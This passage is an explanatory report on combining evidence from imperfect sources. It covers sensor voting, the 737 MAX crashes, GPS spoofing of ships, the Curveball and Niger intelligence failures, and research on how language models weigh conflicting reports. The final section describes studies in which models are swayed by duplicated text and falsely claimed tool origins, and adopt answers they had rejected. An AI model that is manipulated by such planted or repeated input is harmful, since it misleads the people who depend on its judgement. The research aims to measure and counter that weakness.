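When two gauges disagree, a program can tell that something is wrong but not which gauge to ignore. With three gauges, it can take the middle value. If they read 2.0, 2.1 and 9.9 m, the average is 4.7 m but the middle value is 2.1 m. One faulty gauge, however extreme its reading, can't move the middle value outside the range of the two good ones.

The number of units needed depends on how they fail:

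| Type of fault | Units needed to tolerate one fault | Units needed to tolerate *f* faults |
|---|---|---|
| The unit stops, and the others can detect this | 2 | *f* + 1 |
| The unit sends everyone the same wrong value | 3 | 2*f* + 1 |
| The unit sends different values to different units | 4 | 3*f* + 1 |

Engineers call the last type an arbitrary or Byzantine fault. It matters when there is no central computer and the units must agree among themselves. Suppose units A, B and C each have a gauge and a processor, and A sends "flooded" to C but "dry" to B. When B and C exchange the reports they received from A, the two reports conflict. B has no way to determine whether A sent two different reports or C altered the one it received.

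Adding a fourth unit, D, solves this problem because B then has three versions of A's report: the one it received from A, C's and D's. If A is faulty, B, C and D all hold the same three versions, so they reach the same conclusion by majority. If C is faulty, B's and D's versions still match and form the majority. Three units can be enough if each signs its messages with a signature nobody else can forge, because B could then see A's signature on both reports.

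All these numbers are based on the assumption that units fail independently. Three gauges of the same model, clogged by the same silt, can all show the same wrong level.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. MCAS, a function of its flight software, automatically pushed the nose down when this angle was too high, but it used only one of the sensors.

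On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the left angle-of-attack sensor, a replacement fitted the day before, was misaligned by about 21° (KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019)). A repair company had most likely calibrated it wrongly. The sensor's wiring worked, so the aircraft's electronics labelled its readings "valid". A 2020 review by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, calls such readings "valid erroneous" data.

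MCAS pushed the nose down in response. The pilots used a switch to raise it, but five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the cycle repeated. In March 2019, wrong data from one sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design reports that the two accidents killed 346 people.

KNKT traces the reliance on one sensor to Boeing's safety analysis. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major", less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", partly because it assumed pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. That rating didn't require a second sensor. Boeing also calculated that losing one sensor and getting wrong data from the other was too unlikely to matter, but wrong data from a single sensor was enough to activate MCAS.

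The second sensor could have exposed the fault. The flight recorder logged the 21° difference during the take-off run, but the pilots saw no warning. Because of a software error, the disagreement alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle display, which Lion Air had not chosen. The previous crew had faced the same fault, switched off the motor that MCAS controlled and landed safely. Their report left out important details. The investigators think that if the crew had seen an alert, they would most likely have recorded the disagreement and the engineers would have found its cause.

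Boeing's revised software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time, it turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight. Otherwise it uses the median of the left reading, the right reading and the value it used last. If the last value was 3° and the sensors now read 4° and 8°, it uses 4°. Including the last value dampens the effect of a sensor whose readings swing up and down.

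Turning MCAS off when the two sensors disagree is reasonable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A system that has to keep running would need a third sensor. The 5.5° limit allows for normal differences between the two sides of the fuselage, so a smaller misalignment can go undetected. If the electronics detect that one sensor has failed, MCAS keeps running on the other, but the new software limits it to one push of at most 2.5° each time the angle of attack gets too high.

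### Why a classifier's confidence is not its reliability

A gauge's reading has a known relation to the river, but the convoy's camera depends on a neural network to interpret its images. The network calculates a raw score for each label and converts the scores into confidence values that add up to 1. If "blocked" gets a confidence of 0.98, the conversion doesn't ensure that the label is right 98% of the time. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern networks are often overconfident.

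The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by one number, the temperature. An engineer chooses the temperature that makes the confidences best fit a set of labelled images. Suppose the raw scores are 4 for "blocked" and 0 for "open", which convert to a confidence of 0.98. If the best temperature is 2, the scores become 2 and 0 and the confidence falls to 0.88. The order of the labels doesn't change, so the network's accuracy stays the same. Lowering confidence is not always right, because networks that work on graphs are frequently underconfident, as *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) points out.

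Even a well-calibrated confidence can cause errors in a fusion program, because it depends on the base rate in the labelled images. If half of those images showed a blocked bridge, a confidence of 0.90 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. On the convoy's road, where the prior odds of a blockage are 1 to 9, the probability is then 0.50, so a program that used 0.90 directly would greatly overestimate the chance of a blockage.

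The calibration also holds only for conditions like those in the labelled images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, the part of a network that turns a picture into features, on satellite and aerial images. On two sets of ordinary colour images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.02 in clear conditions. Under simulated cloud at severity grade 3, it rose to 0.25 for general-purpose encoders and further, to 0.44, for those trained on satellite or aerial images.

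Temperature scaling couldn't fix this because the temperature stays at the value that suited clear images, while cloud reduces accuracy without reducing the raw scores to match. Allowing the networks to decline uncertain images didn't help either. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 0.15, but the networks' confidence scores were still high enough that they answered almost every time. A Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

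Results differ on whether ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks, stay calibrated when conditions change. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* cites a large 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues in which they did, but in Lehmann and colleagues' tests ensembles could not counteract the effect of cloud. This may be because Lehmann and colleagues kept each encoder fixed, so the members of an ensemble may have shared whatever errors the cloud caused in the encoder's features. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports better results under severe changes by correcting each confidence according to its rank among the others. This method works only if the new conditions leave that ranking roughly intact.

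The convoy would do better to measure the camera's detection and false-alarm rates separately in clear weather and fog, and to give the camera little weight in untested conditions. It probably can't get those figures from developers. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers introducing models for satellite and aerial images, and none reported a measure of calibration.

### False positions at sea

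A working sensor still gives wrong readings if its input is false. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the travel times of satellite signals. According to Georgia Tech, these signals are easy to disrupt because they are extremely weak when they reach Earth. Jamming drowns them out, which usually leaves the receiver without a position. If the signals are spoofed, or imitated, the receiver seems to work but gives a false position. Large ships broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), so everyone who tracks a spoofed ship through AIS gets the false position too.

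Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, searched for spoofing in AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels, covering late November 2024 to early February 2025. Their program worked in two stages:

1. **Each ship alone:** A Kalman filter forecast the ship's next position, assuming constant speed and heading. The program flagged positions more than 5 km from the forecast, positions on land and speeds above 60 knots. It recorded an episode only if at least 70% of the positions in a 30-minute window were suspect.
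2. **Ships together:** The program then looked for places where many ships had such episodes at the same time. One ship with an impossible track may have a faulty transponder or a crew that is falsifying its position. When many ships jump together, the likely cause is a transmitter that affects them all.

The researchers found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. Agreement between ships in these hotspots is evidence of a shared cause, so it isn't evidence of where the ships are. The data contain only reported positions, so the researchers could grade the evidence in each region but couldn't compare it with the ships' true positions.

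One hotspot was in the Red Sea, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025 after a spoofing incident and stayed stuck for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues found the same pattern there in January. A navigator with a map of such hotspots could have given satellite positions less weight in that area.

The count probably leaves out subtler attacks. The researchers set the gate at 5 km because harmless errors can reach hundreds of metres, but a gradual deception can stay far below that limit. Srivastava, Srivastava and Vemuri (2026) describe earlier demonstrations in which attackers led ships off course without setting off alarms, using drifts that looked like the effect of wind or currents. In one field test, researchers fed false positions to a 65-metre yacht, according to Ship Technology. A false current of 2 knots would put a ship 3.7 km off course in an hour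 but shift its position by only about 60 m between reports a minute apart.

The war with Iran has made these problems routine in the Strait of Hormuz. Harding (2026) reports in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* that jamming there affects up to 1,000 ships a day and that shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional navigation. Methods such as taking bearings on landmarks are slower, but a false satellite signal can't affect them.

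Tracking data from the Strait of Hormuz can miss ships that are there and show ships that aren't. In September 2026, independent trackers counted fewer than ten ships passing each way, while US naval data showed about 30 transits a day, according to the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026). The centre doesn't explain the gap, but ships that turn off their transponders to avoid attack would disappear from tracking data. In November, a supposed Iranian tanker with no track record signalled that it had sailed past the US blockade. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) describes the route as unlikely. Tracking data is therefore weak evidence of whether a ship is present when the signal is missing or comes from an unknown ship.

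Spoofing on land could also corrupt the convoy's other evidence. If a driver's phone has a false position, an accurate report of a blockage may be attached to the wrong bridge.

### Android earthquake alerts

Google's Android earthquake network achieves good detection with millions of poor sensors by comparing their signals. According to *Android Earthquake Alerts*, a stationary phone that detects shaking sends its approximate location to Google's server. The server uses many such signals to estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude, then sends a "BeAware" alert to places where it predicts light shaking and a louder "TakeAction" alert where it predicts stronger shaking. It revises the estimate as more signals arrive, and may alert a larger area.

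Some invented figures show why pooling works. Suppose the chance that an earthquake starts nearby in a given second is one in ten million. A phone registers shaking half the time if there is an earthquake, and one time in a thousand if there isn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 500, and an earthquake is still very improbable when only one phone registers shaking. If the phones' errors are independent, the probability rises to 2% when two phones register shaking, 93% when three do and 99.98% when four do.

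A shared disturbance removes most of this benefit. For example, an unrelated alert once made many phones vibrate and caused a false alarm. If such an event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each second, the likelihood ratio can't exceed a million, just as the possibility of a campaign limited the value of public reports. The probability of an earthquake then can't exceed 9%, however many phones shake.

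The server therefore needs evidence other than the number of phones. Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026) describes the system as looking for phones that shake in the same "telltale way". Timing could also help, because an earthquake's first wave takes roughly ten seconds to travel 60 km, whereas a notification reaches phones across a whole region almost at once. But waiting to see how the pattern spreads would shorten the warning by the same amount of time.

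By July 2025 the system had detected more than 18,000 earthquakes and sent 790 million phone alerts for over 2,000 of them. The three false alarms that Ars Technica reported would be fewer than one for every 600 earthquakes that led to alerts, although the two counts may not cover the same period. Magnitude errors are more common. The median error of the first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years, but even 0.25 corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in the size of the seismic waves. If the estimate is too low, people in danger may not be warned.

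Missed warnings are harder to count than false ones. Google's survey goes only to people who received an alert, and 85% of the more than 1.5 million who responded called it very helpful. Videos from the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026 show alerts arriving 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking, but people are less likely to film when no alert arrives. A 2026 study of the Marmara Ereğlisi earthquake in Türkiye by Stogaitis and colleagues covers both kinds of error for one event. It reports 90% true positives and 99% precision. If these terms have their usual meanings, the system missed about one in ten of the cases it should have caught, and about one in a hundred of its warnings was wrong.

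## Reports from allies whose sources cannot be inspected

The convoy can check its camera by driving to the bridge, but it can't examine the people behind a partner agency's report. An ally usually passes on a claim, a grade and a short description of the source. In 2002, for example, the CIA described a former US ambassador only as "a contact with excellent access who does not have an established reporting record". The ally withholds the source's name and the notes of what the source said, and often how the source learned it. It may also leave out that two of its reports come from the same person. As late as 2005, readers of most CIA reports from human sources couldn't tell from the text whether a series of reports came from one person repeating a story or from several people who agreed.

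### Originator control

Under the rule of originator control, also known as the third-party rule, whoever supplies intelligence decides who else may see it and how they may use it. *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a report on oversight, calls this the dominant principle of cooperation between countries. The US marking for such material is ORCON. The 1975 definition, reproduced in CIA's *Use of Dissemination and Extraction of Information Controlled by Originator (ORCON) Marking*, reserves it for cases with "unique source sensitivity factors, known to the originator". Another CIA memo says that recipients may not put any part of a marked report into their own products without approval, and objects that some had done so. The rule has exceptions. For example, current US guidance in ODNI's *ICPG 710.1* lets recipients pass marked intelligence to certain US offices without asking again.

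The rule protects sources, but it can also remove the provenance that a fusion system needs. In the bridge example, this could happen in four steps:

1. A driver tells agency A that the bridge is blocked, and A shares the report with agency B under originator control.
2. B, which has no other evidence, concludes that the bridge is blocked.
3. A allows B to send this conclusion to the convoy, but not to say where it came from.
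4. A also reports the blockage to the convoy directly.

The convoy now has reports from two agencies that appear to agree. If each report has the partner agency's likelihood ratio of 8, a program that treats the reports as independent puts the probability of a blockage at 0.88 when it should be 0.47, even though nobody has lied or broken a rule.

Without originator control, intelligence services would probably share less, because they would lose control of their secrets as soon as they passed them on. Kartalova (2024) notes in *Trust and the Exchange of EU Classified Information* that originator control is nonetheless widely considered "a major impediment" to sharing intelligence.

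### Curveball

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA sent almost 100 reports from him to other US agencies.

US analysts could check whether his story was consistent and technically plausible. American contractors replicated the design he described and found it worked, and other intelligence confirmed that some of the buildings existed. But these checks showed only that such a factory was possible and that he knew something about the sites. The analysts couldn't question him about whether he had worked on the programme, because the BND refused access, saying he would not speak to Americans. The DIA's human-intelligence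 service made no attempt to vet him, because it saw itself as a conduit and thought judging the source was the analysts' job.

Several people did raise doubts:

| Date | Doubt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | A US official who met Curveball found him hung over and fluent in English, although the BND had said he spoke none | CIA analysts heard about it informally, but supervisors in the CIA's operations branch received it by email only in February 2003 |
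| 2001 | Two foreign services noted that satellite images showed a wall across the route his mobile factories supposedly took | Analysts suggested that the wall was temporary and meant to deceive them |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service wrote that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators | The same service still thought much of his reporting was true, and analysts kept their confidence in it |
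| Autumn 2002 | A BND representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator | The chief recalled telling three offices, but thought it unimportant because he assumed there were other sources |
| December 2002 | A CIA operations officer argued that nobody had vetted him properly | A weapons analyst who found his reports detailed and accurate won the argument |
| January 2003 | A CIA station abroad warned that nobody had been able to verify his information | His claims stayed in a major speech the following week |

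In October 2002, US agencies stated with high confidence in a joint assessment that Iraq had biological weapons. They attributed the claim about mobile factories to multiple sources. There were four, but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and the others one each. The DIA had declared one of the others a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report or attached the warning to it, so analysts began using it again in July. Another of the four later took back his story.

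The assessment also called Curveball "credible". The analysts apparently meant that his story was technically plausible, but readers would naturally take the word to mean that he was reliable. A rating of F on the Admiralty scales, which means that a source's reliability cannot be judged, would have been more accurate.

The people who relied on Curveball discounted doubts about him, and the doubters often didn't know how much depended on him. Analysts interpreted years of failed searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the factories were well hidden. A failed search is weak evidence against a hidden factory if the inspectors had little chance of finding it, but it can never be evidence that the factory exists. If inspectors would find an existing factory 30% of the time, a failed search has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 for the factory's existence.

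Curveball's claims also influenced the assessment of Iraq's chemical weapons. A senior chemical weapons analyst recalled that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq's chemical programme was small. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because a country hiding biological weapons seemed likely to be hiding chemical ones too. An AI system that treated the biological and chemical assessments as separate evidence of Iraq's intentions would have counted his reports twice.

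On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had biological weapons and the means to make them. This claim relied mainly on information the CIA had obtained indirectly from Curveball, according to the National Security Archive. Nobody had told Powell about the doubts about Curveball. The division chief said he had warned the CIA's director and deputy director, but neither remembered it.

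The German side is less well documented. A BND official told the Los Angeles Times for *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’* that Curveball was not psychologically stable, and a senior German intelligence official said that "we made clear we could not verify the things he said". In the US account, the BND officially considered him reliable, and its representative had warned that it would publicly deny any doubts to avoid embarrassment. The Los Angeles Times reports that the presidential commission that investigated the case did not interview his German handlers.

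After the invasion, US investigators learned that Curveball's employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began. Travel records showed that he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports in May. It suspected that he had lied to get asylum, a motive he would have had whether or not Iraq had the weapons.

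### The Niger uranium claims

Many reports repeated the claims of one person, Curveball. Before the same war, one set of forged documents came to look like independent findings by several governments.

The CIA reported in October 2001 that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq, and in February 2002 it added the supposed exact text of the agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* traces both reports to one foreign service, widely reported to be Italian. In September 2002 the British government publicly claimed that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. A French official told US diplomats that November that France also believed there had been an attempt to buy uranium from Niger, the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004.

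An American official could therefore have counted Italy, Britain and France as three sources, even though France had based its initial assessment on the same documents that the United States had given to UN nuclear inspectors. The US government learned this in March 2003, according to a passage from the committee's report quoted by Talking Points Memo. The text in the CIA's February 2002 report contained the same errors as those documents, so it almost certainly came from them too. It is harder to tell how independent the British claim was, because the alleged corroborating information "was not shared with us", as the CIA complained in a passage quoted in a US government memo published by the Justice Department.

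US agencies had a chance to find the common origin. On 9 October 2002 an Italian journalist, whose source had wanted €15,000 for the documents, gave copies to the US embassy in Rome. A State Department analyst soon noticed a "funky" embassy stamp. The same stamp was on another document in the set, which described an implausible military campaign by a group of countries that included Iraq and Iran. CIA analysts didn't try to get copies because they thought they already had the exact text. A CIA officer seems to have picked up a set at a meeting anyway, but filed it in a vault.

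The analysts received copies on 16 January 2003. Twelve days later, President Bush said in his State of the Union address that the British government had learned that Iraq had tried to get uranium from Africa. The CIA had told Congress the previous October that the British had exaggerated this point. Attributing the claim to an ally may have made it sound better supported, although the CIA doubted the ally's evidence.

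UN inspectors quickly recognised the documents as forgeries. One letter, for example, referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. In *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger*, dated 11 March 2003, the CIA accepted that the documents were not authentic. In its *Niger Conclusions*, the Senate committee judged that until October 2002 analysts could reasonably suspect an attempt to buy uranium, but that they should then have obtained and examined the documents.

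The result of a check can take longer to report than the claim itself. In November 2002 the US Navy reported that uranium from Niger was in a warehouse in Benin. US officials looked inside on 17 December and saw what seemed to be bales of cotton, but the DIA's human-intelligence service didn't report this until 10 February, after the president's speech.

### How to weight an allied report

An ally is a channel with its own error rate, which limits the value of even an excellent source. Suppose an agency has an informant as accurate as the convoy's camera, with a detection rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. The agency reverses the message 5% of the time, perhaps because a translator misses a "not". If *d* is the probability that the informant says "blocked" and *e* is the agency's error rate, then

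probability that the agency reports "blocked" = *d*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *d*)*e*

This gives 0.86 if the bridge is blocked and 0.095 if it is open. The likelihood ratio is 9, half the informant's own ratio of 18. Even a perfect informant would have a ratio of only 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 through this channel. When the convoy has checked the agency's past reports directly, its measured rates already include the errors made along the chain, so it should not discount for them again.

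The ally may also have an interest in the outcome. Suppose the partner agency wants the convoy to take the detour, which passes the agency's own clinics, and has a 10% chance of reporting "blocked" whatever the facts. Its detection rate rises from 0.80 to 0.82, but its false-alarm rate rises from 0.10 to 0.19. The likelihood ratio of a "blocked" report falls from 8 to 4.3, and the probability of a blockage after one falls from 0.47 to 0.32. An "open" report keeps its original ratio of 0.22 because the agency has no reason to invent it. The convoy can therefore give full weight to reports that go against an ally's interest. If the agency had the same interest while the convoy was building up the agency's record, the measured false-alarm rate again includes the effect.

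The ally's grades need translating as well, since two services can mean different things by "B2". Agreeing on definitions helps less than comparing each service's grades with what later proved true. Suppose the convoy has checked the bridge on 1,000 days, of which 100 were blocked and 900 open:

| "Blocked" reports with this grade | On 100 blocked days | On 900 open days | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a blockage |
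|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner agency, B2 | 40 | 18 | 20 | 0.69 |
| Partner agency, C3 | 40 | 72 | 5 | 0.36 |
| Second agency, B2 | 60 | 90 | 6 | 0.40 |

The second agency's B2 is worth about as much as the partner agency's C3. A program can use these ratios directly, without deciding what "usually reliable" means in either service. The table also separates the partner agency's stronger reports from its weaker ones, which the single ratio of 8 does not. Getting enough checked reports is difficult, and for secret programmes like Iraq's the truth may not come out until after the decision. For a rare grade or a new ally, the program should start from the average for similar services.

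Finally, the convoy should limit the combined weight of reports that may share a source. Suppose several allies all report "blocked", and each has the same rates as the partner agency. In a simple model, either all the reports come from one source or all are independent. The table gives the probability of a blockage.

| Chance that all share one source | Two allies | Three allies | Five allies |
|---|---|---|---|
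| 0 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.9997 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

If there is an even chance that the allies share a source, no number of them can raise the probability above 0.59. Beyond a certain point, more agreement lowers it slightly, because unanimity is evidence of a single source, as it is with planted public reports. When some reports share a source and others don't, the effective number of sources gives a better approximation. If the convoy can't estimate the chance that the reports share a source, the safest simple rule is to give the whole group the weight of its strongest report.

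### What allies would have to exchange

The convoy could replace much of this guesswork with facts if allies sent a few additional details with each report:

- **An anonymous source identifier:** a code that stays the same whenever the same person is the source. With one, a program would have recognised almost 100 reports about mobile factories as coming from a single person.
- **The basis and date:** whether the source saw the event or heard about it, and when.
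- **The inputs:** whether the ally's conclusion already uses reports that the recipient has from elsewhere.
- **Corrections:** a warning or withdrawal linked to every report from that source and every assessment based on them.
- **Results of checks:** which earlier reports proved right, by grade.

Intelligence services have serious reasons to withhold source identifiers. An identifier lets a reader link all of one person's reports, which could expose the source if, for example, only one official attended all the meetings described. CIA officers feared that if Curveball's identity came out, the family he had left in Iraq would be killed. In at least two cases before the Iraq war, foreign services withheld a source's identity because they feared leaks. The Atlantic Council says risk aversion and the protection of national capabilities dominate US intelligence sharing, although it credits the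 war in Ukraine with prompting better sharing.

Identifiers also won't match if two services each assign their own code to the same informant. The services could both scramble the informant's name with the same formula and compare the results, but either could then identify the other's informant by scrambling the names of everyone it suspected and looking for a match. Alternatively, a recipient could ask whether two particular reports share a source and be told "yes", "no" or "unknown". This would reveal less than a permanent code, and the convoy would know to apply a cap even if the answer was "unknown".

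Peisert, Bishop and Talbot (2017), in *A Model of Owner Controlled, Full-Provenance, Non-Persistent, High-Availability Information Sharing*, propose combining originator control with a full record of provenance. The two are compatible in principle, since a computer could use the record to detect that reports share an origin without showing the record to the analyst. But the allies would still have to enter truthful records and trust whoever ran the computer.

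### Shared AI platforms in NATO

NATO's shared systems do not yet seem to solve this problem. According to a report on AI research from NATO's chief scientist, operational processes lacked automatic credibility assessment and a way to detect circular reporting, among other things. NATO has since approved a public Data Quality Framework, meant to make the alliance's data accurate, complete and reliable (NATO, 2025). Good data management would make provenance easier to record.

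Little public information exists on how these platforms handle source grades, or whether they translate grades between services. Officials and analysts have said more about the obstacles to sharing. In Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026), Lynch, a NATO official, describes the need to combine commercial satellite data with national and partner intelligence across 32 national classification systems. He says commercial data enters NATO mostly through "exceptions and workarounds". Finabel (2026), a European military organisation, still considers NATO's intelligence sharing insufficient despite new platforms and networks. An Atlantic Council analysis attributes the problem more to speed, integration and trust than to a shortage of sensors.

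When an ally uses AI to produce a report, the recipient can't inspect the model either. According to Developments Today's *NATO sees governance, not data supply, as the bottleneck*, Lynch argued that allies need to know which model produced a result, what data it was trained on, what assumptions it relies on and what confidence threshold applies. He also called for a common AI model and interface. This would make results easier to exchange and compare, but it could also make allies' reports less independent. If two allies buy the same satellite image of the bridge and the same model mistakes a shadow for a truck, the convoy will receive the same error in two national reports. To prevent double counting, each report would need to identify the image as well as the model.

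## How language models weigh conflicting sources

Suppose the convoy pastes all its reports into a language model's prompt and asks whether the bridge is blocked. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and its probabilities for "blocked" and "open" serve as a combined estimate. How much each report counts depends on patterns the model learned in training, and it can change with the source's name, the wording, the order of the reports and the number of times a claim appears. Researchers measure this hidden weighting by changing one feature of the prompt at a time and recording how the answer changes.

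### Source labels and repetition

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's nationality. The models chose between the two answers, and the researchers measured how much the answers' probabilities changed when they labeled the tables as coming from government agencies, newspapers, named individuals or social media accounts. They invented all the people and sources so that the models' knowledge of real ones couldn't affect the result, and showed each of the 7,440 conflicts with the tables in both orders.

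Government agencies came first in the combined ranking, followed by newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. All 13 favoured labelled information over unlabelled, and sources with more readers or followers over those with fewer. This resembles a crude judgement of reliability, and the convoy would also usually give a partner agency more weight than a passer-by. But the ranking depends on the type of source, not its record, and a passer-by who is looking at the bridge may know more about it than a government office.

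Repetition reversed the ranking. The researchers set one government table against a claim from social media, which they presented in three ways:

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average change in the models' preference (percentage points) | Claim the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two tables, each from a different account | 33.9 | Social media |
| One table that names both accounts | 6.2 | Government |
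| Two tables, both from the same account | 30.0 | Social media |

How often the text appeared had far more effect than how many sources it came from. If this holds for the convoy's reports, pasting in one text message twice could outweigh the partner agency's report, while a note that two people had sent the same message would have little effect.

Asking a model which sources are credible is an unreliable way to find out how it weights them. When Schuster and colleagues asked, the answers contradicted the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. Instructing the model to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original ranking.

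Fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrow task, worked better. The researchers used Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models. They kept one copy frozen and gave it prompts without repetition, then trained a second copy to match its probabilities when one of the tables appeared twice. They also added a prompt about credibility. In conflicts between a government source and an unlabelled claim, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The training examples included only newspapers and individuals, so the improvement carried over to new types of source. However, the researchers tested this on only one small model, which chose between tables without writing out any reasoning. They acknowledge that deleting the duplicate table would also have worked.

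### The model's own prior

A model may favour one answer before it reads any report. Kawada and Kellis studied this with more than ten million trials on 12 models, using arithmetic, logic puzzles and science problems with answers they could check. They first measured the probability *q* that a model gave to each possible answer by itself. Then they showed it a proposed answer, either as a tool's output or as a remark from the user, and measured the new probability *p*. Their formula is

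*p*(*y*) ∝ *q*(*y*)ʷ × e^φ(*y*)

Here *y* is any possible answer, *w* is the weight on the model's prior, and φ is the push from the evidence, which is zero for every answer except the proposed one. (In practice some of the push also reached nearby answers.) Dividing the formula for the proposed answer by the formula for another answer gives

odds after = (odds before)ʷ × strength of the evidence

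Under Bayes' rule, *w* is 1 and the strength is the likelihood ratio. If a source is right with probability *r*, and a fraction *ν* of its errors would be this particular wrong answer, the ratio is *r* ÷ [(1 − *r*)*ν*].

Suppose a model must calculate 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator outputs 137. Without the calculator, the model favours 127 over 137 by 1,000 to 1. The calculator is right 90% of the time, and one in a hundred of its errors would be 137, so its output has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ (0.10 × 0.01) = 900 in favour of 137. Bayes' rule then gives odds of 1,000 to 900 in favour of 127. Raising the prior odds to the power *w* = 0.4 shrinks them from 1,000 to 1 to about 16 to 1, and the probability of 137 rises to 0.98.

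In the nine models tested on arithmetic, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65, so all of them gave their own prior too little weight. *w* was lower when the answer came as a tool's output (0.00 to 0.44) than when it came from a user (0.30 to 0.85). If the same weighting applied to the base rate for the bridge, a model with a *w* of 0.4 would respond to a single public report by raising the probability of a blockage from 0.10 to 0.55 instead of 0.25.

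The formula also makes the order of reports matter, because each new report reduces the weight of everything before it. With a *w* of 0.4, a public report followed by the camera's report of "blocked" gives a probability of 0.95, and the reverse order gives 0.87. Bayes' rule gives 0.86 for both. In the tests, later messages counted for more, although most models discounted the earlier ones less than the formula predicts.

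A model is most likely to adopt a suggested wrong answer when it already tends to give that answer. When the prompt proposed Gemma 4 31B's own most common wrong answer, the model adopted it on 65% of trials, compared with only 6% for other comparable wrong answers. If a partner agency writes its reports with a similar model, those reports could reinforce the errors that the convoy's model tends to make.

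The same source can therefore help one model and harm another. On problems that the models almost never solved alone, a slightly wrong suggestion raised the share of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6%, presumably because it narrowed the search. On problems they always solved alone, such a suggestion cut the share from 100% to 41%. Kawada and Kellis conclude that whether to consult a source should depend on both the source's reliability and how well the model does without it.

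Models also respond to a message's stated origin. All nine adopted a wrong number more often when a user attributed it to a calculator than when the user stated it as a belief, with a median difference of 18 percentage points. But a user can cite a calculator without having used one, just as anyone who texts the convoy can write that the bridge camera shows a blockage. No model can establish where a message came from using only text that the sender controls, so the researchers recommend attaching a cryptographic tag to genuine tool output and checking the tag outside the prompt.

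### Adopting answers after rejecting them

A model that can detect a bad report may still be influenced by it. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles in which a solution must satisfy every condition on a list. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The researchers gave each model the same invalid solutions in two separate tasks, once to check and once as suggestions while it solved the puzzles.

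Eleven of the 12 models rejected 90% to 100% of the invalid solutions when they could write out their working, and the twelfth rejected 73%. Yet in the solving task, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had rejected. Qwen3 32B rejected all the invalid solutions when checking them but adopted all of them when solving. The gap was usually smaller in physics and molecular biology. In the 18 cases where a model's checking was informative enough to compare, the model adopted 42% to 99% of the answers it had rejected, and in 13 of those cases it adopted more than 80%.

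The models may have adopted wrong answers partly because they could not find the right ones themselves. The smallest solved only 2.6% of the logic puzzles alone. But most also made little use of the chance to check. In the science tests, ten of the 12 wrote a median of at most 33 tokens (word fragments) of working, out of 4,096 allowed. The exception, Gemma 4 31B, adopted wrong answers on 93% of trials when it had to answer at once, compared with 45% of the trials with its shortest working and 21% of those with its longest.

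The convoy should therefore make the check a separate step. It could use one prompt to check whether a report contradicts the map or the other evidence, then use ordinary software to withhold any report that does. The largest models in these tests had 70 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may be better at using their own checks.

### Counting each source once

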